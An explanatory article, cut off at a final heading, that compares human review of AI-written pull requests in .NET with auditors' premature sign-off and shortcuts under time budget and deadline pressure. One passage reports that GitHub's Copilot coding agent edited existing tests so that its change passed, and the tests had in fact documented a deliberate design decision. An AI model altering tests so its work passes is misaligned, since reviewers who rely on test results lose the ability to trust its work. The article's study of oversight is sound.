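# Time pressure and the decline of careful human review of AI work

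## What is human review of AI work, and why compare it with auditing?

Human review of AI work means that a person examines an AI system's work and can accept, correct or reject it before it takes effect. Programmers review code this way, doctors review readings of scans, and lawyers review drafts. Organizations rely on review because AI systems make mistakes and because somebody has to answer for the result. Review only works if the reviewer has time to look, and AI systems can now produce work much faster than people can read it. Auditors face a similar problem when their firm allots fewer hours than the checking needs, and accounting researchers have been studying how they respond since the 1970s.

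### One pull request, from assignment to merge

In *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026), Stephen Toub of Microsoft describes going through old bug reports on his phone at a birthday party he attended with one of his children on a Saturday in October 2025. The bugs were in .NET, the software platform that most of Microsoft's own services run on. Over an hour, he assigned more than 20 of them to GitHub's Copilot coding agent, an AI system that takes a written description of a problem and returns a pull request, a proposed code change that someone reviews before merging it into the main version.

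One of the bugs could crash a program when several parts of it read the same data object at once. The object builds an internal lookup table the first time anything reads it. Two simultaneous readers could each build their own table, and a later search would look in one for an entry that belonged to the other. Toub already suspected this cause. He asked the agent to confirm or dispute it and told it roughly what the fix should be.

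According to the public record on GitHub (2025), the site that hosts the code, the agent asked Toub for a review at 15:35 on 11 October. At 15:44 he marked the change as ready, which triggered an automatic review by a second AI system. That system read both changed files and left no comments. Its summary listed, among the good points, that the change had kept an existing "memory barrier", an instruction that makes the processor do things in order. By 16:12 the agent had finished a revision that removed the barrier as unnecessary. Toub merged the change on 13 October, with 84 of 86 automated checks passed. By his account, the whole review took about ten minutes, most of it spent on two minor cleanup suggestions. Removing the barrier was presumably one of them.

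Ten minutes may well have been enough, since the change touched two files and the reviewer had guessed the cause in advance. But someone who had only the timestamps would see that the change spent two days in review, and could not tell that the reviewer had spent ten minutes on it.

### The approval and the diligence behind it

Diligence here means the examination a reviewer carries out, as distinct from the approval the system records afterwards. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* lists eight steps for giving an approval. All the diligence has to happen in the fourth, "Review the changes in the pull request". The other seven are opening pages, typing a summary and clicking buttons.

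Another pull request from that Saturday shows why the fourth step can matter. The agent had made the .NET pattern-matching library reject a piece of odd syntax, as a bug report proposed, and had edited the existing tests so that they passed. A reviewer who checked only the test results would have found nothing wrong. Toub read the tests it had changed and realized that they documented a deliberate design decision. The old behaviour was right, so he closed both the pull request and the bug report.

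Researchers who want to measure reviewers' diligence from outside mostly have to count comments, which is a rough measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one large company, separates substantive reviews, which include at least one comment written by a person, from silent approvals, which include none. Of the 535 agent-written pull requests that the .NET team merged in ten months, 12 had no comments at all. Toub is confident that a person reviewed each of those before it was merged. He may be right, but the record would look the same if nobody had read them. Counting comments can also miss reviews that did happen, because the people who maintain a project may inspect a change and write nothing down, as *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) points out.

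Since September 2026, an approval on GitHub need not come from a person. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let the AI reviewer give an approval that counts toward the number a project requires, though the setting is off by default. Checking by software in place of a person is called automated review, and anyone counting approvals now has to distinguish automated ones from human ones.

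The errors that matter most are escaped errors, which were in the reviewed item and got through anyway. They are also hard to count. The .NET team later reversed 3 of its 535 merged agent changes, compared with 33 of 4,251 others. That is somewhat reassuring, but a team reverses a change only after someone notices a problem.

### How an audit is organized

A financial audit is an independent check of a company's accounts that ends in a published opinion on whether they give a fair picture. *Auditor Responses to Cost Controls* (Pierce and Sweeney, 2003), a study of large accounting firms in Ireland, describes a routine that is much the same at all of them. Before the work begins, a manager or partner approves a work programme, which lists the tests the team must perform, and a time budget, which allots hours to those tests. Junior staff do most of the testing and sign off each step on the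 programme as they finish it.

More senior people then review the working papers, the written record of what the staff did and found. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, sets the rules for this review. Under its standard *AS 1201*, supervisors must evaluate whether the team performed and documented the work and whether the results support the conclusions. The partner in charge can get help with this but keeps the primary responsibility. *AS 1215* requires the papers to show that the work "was in fact performed", who did it, who reviewed it and on what date. An experienced auditor with no connection to the job should be able to follow them. If the papers leave out some of the work, the auditor's spoken assurance that it was done is not enough.

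The two documents can conflict. The work programme sets a target for quality and the time budget sets a target for cost, but the required quality may not be achievable at that cost. When it isn't, as Pierce and Sweeney explain, the firm can find a more efficient method or absorb the loss. If it does neither, the auditor doing the test has to deal with the problem. The auditor can overrun the budget and accept the consequences, ask for more hours, or ask the manager to agree to less work. The auditor can also finish the job and hide some of the hours, or do less work without telling anyone.

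### The vocabulary of time pressure

Researchers distinguish time budget pressure, the strain of having too few allotted hours for the work, from deadline pressure, the strain of a fixed finishing date. Margheim, Kelley and Pattison (2005), in *An Empirical Analysis Of The Effects Of Auditor Time Budget Pressure*, illustrate the difference with several versions of an imaginary audit of a small software company, a job that normally took two people four weeks. In the tight-budget version, the client had bargained the fee down by 20%, and the audit firm had cut the hours by about as much. In the tight-deadline version, the client was in merger talks and needed its accounts early, which removed about 20% of the calendar time.

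An auditor with a tight time budget can appear to meet it by finishing the work at home and leaving those hours off the timesheet. Underreporting hours doesn't help with a tight deadline, because the due date stays the same.

Under-reporting of time means recording fewer hours on a job than one worked. Premature sign-off, which is worse, means marking a required audit step as done without completing it, when no other step covers the same work and the auditor has not noted the omission. An auditor who skips a test and records that they skipped it has not signed off prematurely, because the next reader of the file can see what is missing. In Bernardi and Arnold's account, under-reporting leaves a properly completed audit with a false timesheet, whereas premature sign-off raises the chance that the auditor accepts misstated accounts as correct.

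Quality-threatening behaviour is the wider category and covers any shortcut that could lower the quality of the audit. It includes premature sign-off, accepting a client's weak explanation and testing a smaller sample than planned. Nehme, Michael and Haslam (2022) still used these terms in *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour*, which surveyed auditors at the four largest firms in Britain about both pressures, premature sign-off and under-reporting.

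### How a code review is organized

Code review used to be much more like an audit. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces its history back to the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976. A trained moderator ran a meeting in which people with assigned roles worked through written checklists and recorded defects. No code moved on until someone had verified the corrections. Fagan reported that inspections could in some cases catch up to 80% of errors before testing began. They were also slow, and from the 1990s programmers increasingly replaced them with lighter methods, first patches sent by email and later pull requests. Programmers kept explicit approval before merging but mostly dropped the assigned roles and the meeting.

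A typical pull request has no work programme. This makes the term "premature sign-off" hard to apply, because by definition someone must have skipped a required step. The nearest equivalent is approving a change without reading it, but an approval without comments does not by itself prove that this happened.

Review usually has no time budget either. It gets whatever time is left after the reviewer's other work. Toub describes adding to this problem himself. On a flight in January 2026, again with only a phone, he had the agent open nine pull requests. Changes that complicated each need at least 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so in a few idle hours he had created 5 to 9 hours of work for his colleagues.

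GitHub does keep one part of the audit tradition, which is independence. If a project requires approvals, GitHub does not count one from the person who asked Copilot for the change, so someone else has to approve it. This is more than a formality. Toub, for example, was checking an answer to his own question, with his own theory in it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues in which people involved in AI-written pull requests often steered the agent and less often reviewed its code independently.

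### Likenesses and differences

| | Financial audit | Review of AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to count | Hours charged against the budget | Changes merged, days taken to merge |
| Hard to see | How well staff performed each test | How closely the reviewer read |
| What the signature is | A sign-off against a listed step | An approval, often with no comment |
| Who does the work | Audit staff carry out the tests themselves | An AI system writes the code and a person reads it |
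| Who can explain the work | The person who did it | The AI system, in more generated text |
| What limits the volume | The number of clients and staff | Very little |
| Outside reasons for care | Licensing, legal liability, inspection | Mostly the organization's own rules |

The first three rows support the comparison. In both kinds of work, a manager can see every week what checking costs but can hardly see how good it is, and other people rely on a signature for work they did not watch. The remaining rows give reasons to be careful with the comparison.

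Reviewers' main difficulty is still understanding why a change was made, according to Kamalı and colleagues. They can usually ask a human author. An AI agent will also answer questions, sometimes usefully. In one of the nine pull requests from the flight, the agent's own description warned against merging, and the team closed it. But the agent's answer is more AI output that the reviewer has to judge. Auditors have the same problem with clients' explanations, which is why "accepting a weak explanation" is on their list of shortcuts.

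The biggest difference between auditing and reviewing AI work is probably volume. An audit firm that takes on more clients earns more fees and can hire more staff. An engineer with an agent can multiply other people's review work with almost no extra effort. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times. Audit research has mostly studied time budgets that were 10 or 20% too tight, and it is unclear how well its findings apply to larger shortfalls.

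Auditors also have more to fear than reviewers of AI-written code. They need a licence, and US securities law specifically mentions their responsibility as experts when their report supports a company's registration to sell securities. PCAOB inspectors also examine their files. The inspectors choose which audits to examine, partly by risk and partly at random, and the firm has no say, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021). Code reviewers face nothing quite like this, though open-source projects have begun to set their own rules. These generally permit AI help but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability, according to the summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026). If auditors sign off work they have not done even when inspectors choose the files, that is a bad sign for code review, though auditors also work under fee pressure that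 a salaried engineer may never feel.

The comparison is therefore a hypothesis. It predicts that where an organization counts throughput (the number of items finished in a given time) but cannot see diligence, a shortage of review time will reduce diligence first, while approvals continue at the usual rate. It could be wrong in several ways. Reviewers might keep their standards and let the queue grow, as auditors do when they overrun a budget. A week after Toub's flight, three of the nine pull requests were still open, partly because nobody had got to them. Reviewers might instead do the reading in the evenings, losing free time but still checking the work carefully. Or reviews might get shorter because the AI's work has improved and needs less checking, in which case a ten-minute review would be enough.

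## What do auditors do when the time budget is too small?

Auditors mostly work harder, which they gave as their most common response to a tight budget in three surveys published between 1982 and 2003. Many also hid some of the hours they worked, and a smaller group did less checking than they signed for. It is hard to say how much smaller that group was, because nearly all the evidence comes from asking auditors to admit to things their firms forbid.

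Researchers began studying this question in the 1970s. According to Bernardi and Arnold's *Auditor Underreporting and Premature Sign-Off*, Rhode found in 1978 that most public accountants in the United States had at some time signed off a required step without doing it. Alderman and Deitrick surveyed another 274 American auditors in 1982, and later researchers reused their questions. In *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe* (2002), Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues counted 22 earlier articles, only five of which had respondents from outside the United States.

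Some of the fullest evidence comes from Ireland. Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor time budget pressure*, examined how auditors' behaviour varied with the tightness of their budgets. In early 1999 Pierce and Sweeney surveyed largely the same firms with a longer list of questions. They sent 316 questionnaires through the internal mail of four of the five largest firms in Ireland (the fifth declined to take part). Auditors replied anonymously and directly to the researchers, who received 130 usable responses, a rate of 41%. Half came from juniors in their second year of training and half from seniors in their third. Early and late respondents gave similar answers, which is a standard check for bias, but it cannot rule out that the auditors with the most to hide did not reply.

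### Responses to a tight budget

Pierce and Sweeney listed eight responses to an unattainable budget and asked auditors how often they used each one, on a five-point scale from "never" to "nearly always". They compared the answers with the earlier Irish figures and with those of Kelley and Seiler, who had asked American auditors a similar question in 1982. The percentages below are for auditors who used each response at least sometimes.

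| Response | Kelley and Seiler, US, 1982 | Otley and Pierce, Ireland, 1996 | Pierce and Sweeney, Ireland, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work harder and charge all the time | 90% | 75% | 93% |
| Work at the normal pace and charge all the time | not asked | not asked | 71% |
| Ask for a bigger budget and get it | 57% | 36% | 33% |
| Work in one's own time without recording it | 33% | 54% | 37% |
| Move the hours to a code that no client pays for | 19% | 40% | 25% |
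| Lower the quality of the work to meet the budget | 10% | 36% | 19% |
| Ask for a smaller work programme and get it | not asked | not asked | 20% |
| Move the hours to a different client | not asked | 12% | 14% |

The 71% of auditors in the second row sometimes kept working at their usual speed and charged for all their time, which presumably meant going over budget. So a shortage of time does not always lead to less checking. In many cases, the firm paid for the extra hours.

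Auditors in Ireland got the budget changed much less often than those in the American survey. The question covered both requesting a change and getting it, so a low figure could mean that auditors kept quiet or that managers refused. There is some reason to suspect that they kept quiet. McNair's 1991 study of American firms, which Pierce and Sweeney cite, described time budgets as "undiscussable". Pierce and Sweeney also found that seniors got the work programme cut less often than juniors did. They suggest that time pressure may become harder to talk about as people rise in the firm, or that managers are less willing to cut a senior's work because it matters more. The frequency of these cuts was the only significant difference between the two grades, even though the juniors had been in the job for little more than a year.

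### Hidden hours

When Pierce and Sweeney asked about under-reporting directly, without tying it to tight budgets, 39% of respondents said they did it at least sometimes. The hidden hours came to 5.4% of the hours they charged correctly, which would be about two hours in a forty-hour week. Most of the hidden hours were worked in their own time, about a third were moved to codes that no client pays for, and very few were charged to other clients. The 5.4% compares with 10.9% in the earlier Irish survey and 3.2% in a 1990 American survey by Kelley and Margheim.

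Whether underreporting hours harms the firm is disputed. The client gets some of the checking free, but firms forbid the practice because next year's budget may be based on the false records. Drawing on interviews with partners and seniors, Sweeney and Pierce add in *Good hours, bad hours and auditors' defence mechanisms in audit firms* (2006) that manipulating time records covers more than one activity, though earlier researchers had treated it as only one.

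In the Irish data, auditors' under-reporting of hours had almost no correlation (0.065) with premature sign-off, which means signing off on tests they had skipped. But premature sign-off was correlated with every other shortcut on the questionnaire. Pierce and Sweeney infer that under the same time pressure, some auditors look for the least damaging compromise, while others directly cut the quality of their work.

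Accountants also seem to judge under-reporting and premature sign-off differently. *Underreporting and premature sign‐off in public accounting* reports that those who judged an act by its consequences, and who expected some reward for it, were more likely to under-report their hours. Neither trait predicted premature sign-off. It is easier for an auditor to see unpaid work as a favour to the firm than to see a skipped test that way.

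How a firm pays for overtime may also affect whether auditors report it. Bernardi and Arnold asked auditors at five large American firms to predict how a colleague would report time over budget. The auditors expected fuller reporting at firms that built overtime into the basic salary than at firms that paid overtime as people reported it or didn't pay for it at all.

### Shortcuts in the work itself

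In the 1999 survey, 24% of the Irish auditors said they signed off steps prematurely at least sometimes. Another 48% said they did it rarely, and 28% said never. Pierce and Sweeney also asked about ten other shortcuts. These are the shares who took the main ones at least sometimes:

| Shortcut | At least sometimes |
|---|---|
| Accepted a client's weak explanation | 43% |
| Reviewed client documents superficially | 43% |
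| Chose less troublesome items for a sample | 36% |
| Relied on the client's own work more than seemed appropriate | 31% |
| Copied last year's papers without proper regard for changes in the client's controls | 29% |
| Did less work on a step than seemed reasonable | 21% |
| Cut the sample size without noting it | 15% |
| Kept less documentation than the firm considered acceptable | 10% |

Not one respondent could answer "never" to the whole list, and 84% took at least one of the shortcuts at least sometimes.

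The most common shortcuts are also among the hardest to detect afterwards. When an auditor accepts a weak explanation, the file looks much like one with a good explanation. The next reader can see thin documentation, which is at the bottom of the table. Perhaps auditors avoid the visible shortcuts because a supervisor might catch them, though the survey had no question about this.

None of this shows how much damage the shortcuts did. Pierce and Sweeney did not try to trace the consequences, and they remark that after more than 20 years of such findings nobody had studied how the shortcuts affected the firms or the profession. Skipping a test breaks a rule, but if the accounts happen to be right, nobody has relied on a false number.

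### What auditors say about themselves and about each other

The same respondents gave a much worse account of auditors in general than of themselves. While 24% admitted signing off prematurely at least sometimes, 60% said auditors in general did. For under-reporting, the figures were 39% and 84%. Only 6% thought auditors in general never signed off prematurely, while 28% said they never did so themselves.

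Embarrassment is the obvious explanation for why auditors report less misconduct by themselves than by their colleagues. People tone down their own misdeeds even on an anonymous form, which survey researchers call social desirability bias, and they speak more freely about others. If that explains the gap, the answers about colleagues are closer to the truth. Bernardi and Arnold argue for this, citing psychological research on the "false consensus effect", in which people's guesses about what others would do reflect their own choices. They also point to a 1986 study by Margheim and Pany, in which auditors in all 16 groups rated themselves, on average, less likely than the typical assistant to sign off prematurely or hide hours.

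The auditors may also have sincerely believed what they said. They know what they did themselves, but they know about everyone else's work mostly from gossip and the occasional bad file. Pierce and Sweeney raise this possibility and note that the belief could do harm even if it were false, because an auditor who thinks everyone else meets the budget by skipping steps will feel pressure to do the same. Women reported fewer shortcuts of their own than men did, but more premature sign-off and under-reporting by others. The women may have been more careful and more disapproving, or the men may have been more candid.

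The 60% figure is not an estimate of how many auditors sign off prematurely, because the question was how often auditors do it, and one notorious colleague could lead a whole office to answer "sometimes". The true share who do it at least sometimes is probably above 24%, but the survey gives no good way to estimate how far above.

Bernardi and Arnold at least partly avoided the self-report problem by asking auditors about someone else, so that respondents had no need to protect themselves. They described to 494 managers and seniors an audit senior who had run over budget, asked for more time and been refused. Each auditor divided 100% among four things the senior might do. On average, they gave a 41% chance that the senior would do the work and report only some of the extra time, and a 33% chance that the senior would do the work and report all of it. Doing the work and reporting none of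 the extra time came third, and stopping at the budgeted hour and signing off came last. The auditors therefore thought the senior was far more likely to underreport hours than to skip work.

Arnold and colleagues sorted the admissions of the 150 staff accountants in the McNair study by the penalty that firms enforced. On average, about 70% admitted to practices that carried no penalty, such as taking work home without charging for it. About half admitted to practices that would earn them a talking-to, such as accepting a weak explanation. An average of 28% admitted to the two practices that could get them dismissed, which were superficial reviews (35%) and premature sign-off (21%). This pattern also suggests that auditors turn to serious shortcuts last, but the results would look the same if they took serious shortcuts as often as the others and lied about them to protect their jobs.

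### Why the surveys disagree

The Irish rates are high by international standards. Pierce and Sweeney cite an American survey by Malone and Roberts in which 75% of respondents said they had never signed off prematurely, and a French one by Herrbach in which 92% said so. Both used the same measure as the Irish survey. Raghunathan (1991), in *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, surveyed staff of the eight largest firms and concluded that the practice was "not uncommon" but did not appear to be frequent.

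Here are the published figures side by side, turned round where necessary to give the share who admitted doing it at all.

| Survey | Respondents | Ever signed off prematurely | Figure reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNair (1991) | US staff accountants | 21% | Arnold and colleagues |
| Raghunathan (1991) | US auditors, all levels | about 58% | Arnold and colleagues |
| Malone and Roberts (1996) | US auditors | 25% | Pierce and Sweeney |
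| Otley and Pierce (1996) | Irish seniors | 60% | Pierce and Sweeney |
| Reckers and colleagues (1997) | US seniors | 78%, in the past year alone | Arnold and colleagues |
| Herrbach (2001) | French seniors | 8% | Pierce and Sweeney |
| Pierce and Sweeney (2003) | Irish juniors and seniors | 72% | the same |

The American figures alone run from 21% to 78% within six years. Audit practice is unlikely to have varied that much. The wording of the question, the mix of respondents and how safe they felt answering must explain a good part of the spread, so no single number deserves much weight.

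Some of the disagreement is only apparent, though. Raghunathan based the reassuring conclusion on the 85% of 409 respondents who said they signed off prematurely never, very rarely or rarely. In the Irish survey, which sounds much worse, 76% answered "never" or "rarely". Both results are consistent with most auditors having signed off prematurely at some point and few doing it often.

The French result is an exception, but it may be less comforting than it looks. Herrbach also asked about four other shortcuts, including accepting weak explanations and doing superficial reviews. The French seniors, who almost never admitted to premature sign-off, admitted to more of these than the Irish auditors did, scoring 9.9 against 8.7 on a combined scale from 4 to 20. A low rate of one shortcut can mean that people are using a different one, which is a problem for any organization that monitors only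 one.

### As the budget approaches the impossible

Otley and Pierce found that shortcuts increased sharply as auditors came to see their budgets as close to unattainable, so shortcuts do not seem to increase steadily as budgets tighten. This makes sense if auditors try harmless responses first. Someone who is slightly short of time can work faster or stay late, but only up to a point.

They also found that the client's fee expectations, the work programme and the audit senior's role in setting the budget significantly influenced whether budgets were attainable. Arnold and colleagues report that Cook and Kelley found similar causes in New Zealand, where half the recorded reasons for tight budgets involved fee pressure and about a quarter involved poor planning. Auditors who have to work within a budget have often had little to do with the decision that made it too small.

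At least one survey contradicts the pattern of a sharp rise in premature sign-off. As Nehme and colleagues summarize it, Soobaroyen and Chengabroyan (2006) studied auditors in a developing country and found that premature sign-off increased as budgets tightened, but fell again when budgets were extremely tight. One possible reason is that nobody blames auditors for overrunning a budget everyone knows is unrealistic. The explanation matters for the review of AI-written code, where the time shortfalls can be much larger.

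Both findings rely on auditors' own opinions of their budgets. An auditor who skips steps has a motive to call the budget impossible, and a slow auditor may honestly find a reasonable budget impossible. In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by setting the time limit themselves.

### A puzzle in the Irish figures

Between the two Irish surveys, the share of auditors who said they lowered the quality of their work to meet a tight budget fell from 36% to 19%, but shortcuts in general did not become less common. The average score for premature sign-off hardly changed (from 2.06 to 2.02 on a scale of 1 to 5), and the share who said they never did it dropped from 40% to 28%. The combined score for the four other shortcuts that both surveys covered rose from 8.5 to 8.7. Pierce and Sweeney conclude that something other than tight budgets was driving the shortcuts.

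The increase is tiny and needs little explanation, but the mix of shortcuts changed. Auditors in the later survey were less likely to do too little work on a step and more likely to accept a weak explanation. The share who took at least one of the listed shortcuts at least sometimes rose from 64% to 84%, but the later survey listed ten shortcuts instead of four. It is harder to explain why shortcuts stayed about level while the number of auditors who blamed the budget for poor work nearly halved.

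Deadlines may also lead auditors to take shortcuts. In *Cost–quality conflict in audit firms* (2004), the same two researchers reported that Irish firms had come to rely less on budgets for control. When they measured time pressure as budgets and deadlines together, it was still significantly related to shortcuts and hidden hours, as were how and how often the firm evaluated its staff. Kelly, Margheim and Pattison, in *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure*, found that audit seniors felt deadline pressure more often than budget pressure, and most found it more stressful. More junior staff felt the two about equally. An auditor who rushes a test because the accounts are due on Friday would truthfully say that the budget wasn't the reason, and the same could be true of a programmer who approves a change in a hurry.

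Pierce and Sweeney describe a move in the large firms toward audits with fewer prescribed tests and more judgement, even for juniors. This gives auditors more room to do a job superficially without skipping anything the audit programme lists.

The wording of the questions may also explain why 19% admitted to lowering quality and 43% to accepting weak explanations. One question asked whether auditors "reduce the quality of audit work", which few people like to say of themselves. The others described particular acts, and an auditor can accept a weak explanation from a client without thinking of it as reducing quality. Wording alone would not explain a change between the surveys, however.

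### Dull work, unimportant work and honest mistakes

Auditors give other reasons for cutting corners besides time. Willett and Page (1996), in *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices*, surveyed people who had just passed the final exams of the English and Welsh accounting institute. According to Arnold and colleagues, 60.5% of them named budget pressure as a reason for considering irregular methods, 41.1% named unimportant work, and 30.3% named boring work. Willett and Page also found more irregular auditing where people thought their firm's culture accepted it.

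Raghunathan's respondents said they signed off prematurely mainly because they lacked time or believed the step was not essential. Senior staff seemed the most likely to do this, and the reason they gave most often was that the risk was low. So some of what the surveys count as misconduct is disagreement with the work programme, and an experienced auditor may sometimes be right that a step is pointless. But because the auditor signed for the step, the partner will assume that somebody did it.

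The Irish auditors' answers about where premature sign-off happens partly support the boredom theory. 58% said it happened at least sometimes in the vouching of expenses, where auditors check recorded costs against invoices, one of the most repetitive tasks in auditing. Only 26% said the same of cash. But the highest figure, 63%, was for the review and testing of internal controls, the client's own safeguards against error and fraud. This work is not trivial, because auditors partly rely on those controls when they decide how much else to test.

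All these reasons assume that the auditor knows the work was not done properly. Sweeney and Pierce (2004), in *Management control in audit firms*, interviewed seniors at four of the big firms and concluded that quality-threatening behaviour takes two distinct forms, deliberate and inadvertent. An auditor can skip a test on purpose, or do it too quickly and believe it was done properly. They also thought earlier surveys had measured time pressure itself inadequately.

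Self-report surveys capture deliberate shortcuts at best. People cannot report a lapse they never noticed, so the figures leave out an unknown amount of poor checking. A senior auditor quoted by Nehme and colleagues describes how such a lapse can happen when the firm gives a risky or technical section to somebody without the experience for it, "which happens quite often", and that person misses something important. In reviews of AI output, unnoticed lapses may well be the bigger worry, because a reviewer can hurry through every line of a long, fluent text and believe they have checked it.

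### British auditors, two decades later

Nehme and colleagues handed out 167 questionnaires to auditors at the four largest firms in Britain and received 145 usable replies. They arranged visits through the firms' training seminars, which helps to explain the unusually high response rate. A little over a third of the respondents were trainees with no more than two years' experience. The questionnaire presented statements about what "auditors" do and asked for agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). It did not ask how often respondents did these things themselves, so the results measure opinion in the profession and cannot be compared with the Irish percentages.

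The auditors agreed most strongly that they should not under-report time, even under a tight budget (an average of 1.69). They agreed less strongly that auditors do it anyway by working in their own time (2.01), and that they do it knowingly (2.40). They were divided on premature sign-off (3.17), and their average on accepting light explanations from clients was almost exactly in the middle (3.01). As in the older surveys, auditors were much more willing to acknowledge unreported hours than skipped work.

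The wording seems to have mattered here as well. The statement about premature sign-off used the technical definition. A blunter statement, that auditors under a tight budget declare in their papers that they performed a control they did not perform, describes nearly the same thing but drew clear disagreement, with an average of 3.89. The researchers take such answers as a sign that fake completion is not widespread, and they suggest that training and review by experienced colleagues may be the reason. People may also have disagreed because the sentence sounds like fraud.

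Deadlines troubled these auditors at least as much as budgets. They generally agreed that deadlines had become tighter in recent years (2.22), that firms tended to set them without consultation (2.41) and that they interfered with the proper conduct of an audit (2.57). They also agreed that premature sign-off usually happens in low-risk parts of the audit (2.58), and that auditors concentrate on risky areas to save time (2.40). One senior manager objected to the last statement, saying that auditors are supposed to concentrate on risky areas whether or not they are short of time. An outsider can therefore find it difficult to tell whether an auditor is setting sensible priorities or taking a shortcut.

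Trainees and experienced auditors differed on some of the statements, and each group was readier to believe the one that reflected badly on the other. Trainees disagreed more firmly (4.19) than the experienced auditors who review their files (3.72) that auditors declare work they have not done. Nehme and colleagues read this as a tendency among experienced auditors to blame juniors. That reading fits poorly with Raghunathan, who found that senior people were the most likely offenders, and with the Irish survey, which found hardly any difference between grades. Trainees agreed more strongly than experienced auditors (2.08 against 2.46) that superiors tell people to work faster to meet a deadline.

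## Does time pressure itself make checking worse?

Enough time pressure does make checking worse. When researchers cut the time for a checking task, people usually checked less well, especially on the parts that required judgement. Milder pressure made no difference in some experiments and helped in a few.

The surveys could not settle this, because they relied on auditors' own opinions of how tight their budgets were.

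### Experiments with a time limit

McDaniel (1990), in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance*, had auditors test a company's inventory under tighter and looser time limits. Some followed a structured programme with specific steps, and others had less guidance. Perry (2015) describes the scoring in *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments*. McDaniel split the work into four parts, such as checking whether the company had recorded all its finished goods and whether it had valued them correctly. For each part, McDaniel multiplied the accuracy of the auditor's checking by the adequacy of the sample, then added the four results. One therefore cannot tell from the total whether a low score came from checking too few items or from checking them carelessly.

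Margheim and colleagues report that as the time limit tightened, the auditors became less effective but more efficient, so a manager who tracked only efficiency would have seen an improvement.

Mocadlo (2016), in *How Do Auditors Order Their Tasks*, cites McDaniel's earlier finding that when time ran short, auditors with a structured programme dropped some subtasks and finished the rest. Auditors with an unstructured programme were more likely to do part of each subtask and finish none. A supervisor can spot a missing subtask more easily than slightly incomplete work on every subtask. Code review is closer to the unstructured case, since a pull request rarely comes with a list of steps.

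In *The effect of time pressure on auditor attention*, Braun (2000) gave auditors two jobs at once. The main job was to record evidence of possible errors in the inventory, and the other was to notice anything about the client that might point to fraud. Auditors under time pressure did the main job as well as the others but were worse at noticing signs of possible fraud.

Bowrin and King (2010), in *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness*, gave 63 public accountants a simpler task and a more complex one, each with its own time limit. A shorter limit worsened performance on the complex task but made no difference on the simpler one.

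Mocadlo's own experiment may come closest to an ordinary working day. Auditors from three firms had to fit two tasks into one time limit, and could choose which to do first. The objective task was to verify that a client had recorded its sales correctly. The subjective task was to test an accounting estimate by deciding independently what a reasonable figure would be. Mocadlo reasoned that people can do a subjective task just well enough to satisfy the wording of the instructions, whereas they either do an objective task correctly or they don't. Someone short of time can therefore save more time on the subjective task, and a supervisor would struggle to notice.

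The auditors tended to start with the objective task. Among those who did, a tighter limit worsened the subjective work but not the objective work. Among those who started with the subjective task, a tighter limit hurt both about equally. Some of the damage to subjective work seems to come from leaving it until last. In code review, confirming that the automated tests pass is an objective task that takes seconds. Deciding whether the tests check the right thing is subjective, and a reviewer who is running late can easily fail to get to it.

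### Do people protect the checks that matter most?

Time pressure would do little harm if people cut only the least important checks. Three experiments varied both the time pressure and the risk of error to test whether they do.

Coram, Ng and Woodliff (2004), in *The Effect of Risk Misstatement*, varied the time budget and the risk of misstatement between groups of auditors. They measured how inclined each auditor was to accept doubtful evidence and to cut short a sample already selected. When the risk was high, auditors under a tight budget were less inclined to take one of these shortcuts, but not the other. The researchers suggest that auditors may be strategic about which shortcuts they use. They did not measure how many errors the auditors would have missed, only how willing they were to take shortcuts.

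Mocadlo's result was more discouraging. Auditors who learned that the estimate in the subjective task carried a high risk of error did not do that task any sooner or any better than auditors who thought the risk was low.

The most encouraging result comes from a study of audit managers and partners, who review other people's work and so are the nearest match to people reviewing AI output. In *How Do Audit Workpaper Reviewers Cope with the Conflicting Pressures*, Agoglia, Brazel and colleagues (2010) studied how these reviewers choose whether to discuss the files with the audit team in person or to review the files and communicate electronically. In a survey, reviewers considered in-person review more effective and electronic review more convenient.

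In the experiment that followed, the researchers varied the reviewers' workload pressure and the risk of misstatement. Workload pressure made reviewers more likely to choose electronic review, but only when the risk was low. When the risk was high, they chose to meet the team however busy they were. This is roughly what an organization would want, because the reviewers saved time where an error was unlikely.

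But Agoglia and colleagues measured which form of review people chose, not how many errors they caught. A busy manager can hold a meeting and still pay little attention in it. This may be why their result looks better than Mocadlo's, since choosing a careful review is easier than carrying one out under time pressure.

The reviewers also had information about the risk before they chose. But someone reviewing AI-written code often has to read a change to tell whether it is risky. The .NET pattern-matching change from the first section would have looked safe to anyone who had seen only the test results.

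### When a problem is inconvenient

Time pressure can also affect people who have already found the problem. Bennett (2012), in *Do Auditors' Perceptions of Materiality Change in Response to Approaching Deadlines?*, tested this with a rule from American auditing. Auditors of listed companies must give an opinion on the client's internal controls, and the opinion must be adverse if a serious ("material") weakness exists at the end of the year. If the auditor finds the weakness early enough, the client can fix it and the auditor can test again before then. A weakness found in the last few days leaves little time for this, which is very awkward for both the auditor and the client.

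Bennett described a control weakness to auditors and varied how close the deadline was and who was at fault for the late start of testing. The auditors judged the weakness less material when the deadline was close and the delay was their own fault. Auditors who were at fault were also willing to retest fewer items and tolerate a higher failure rate among them. When the deadline had already passed, auditors judged the weakness more material, even though they still had reasons to want a clean opinion.

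A lack of time to think doesn't explain this very well. The auditors seem to have played down a problem they had no time to deal with. A programmer who finds a flaw an hour before a release could do the same, and might even leave a thoughtful comment in the record explaining why the flaw is minor.

### When pressure helps or does nothing

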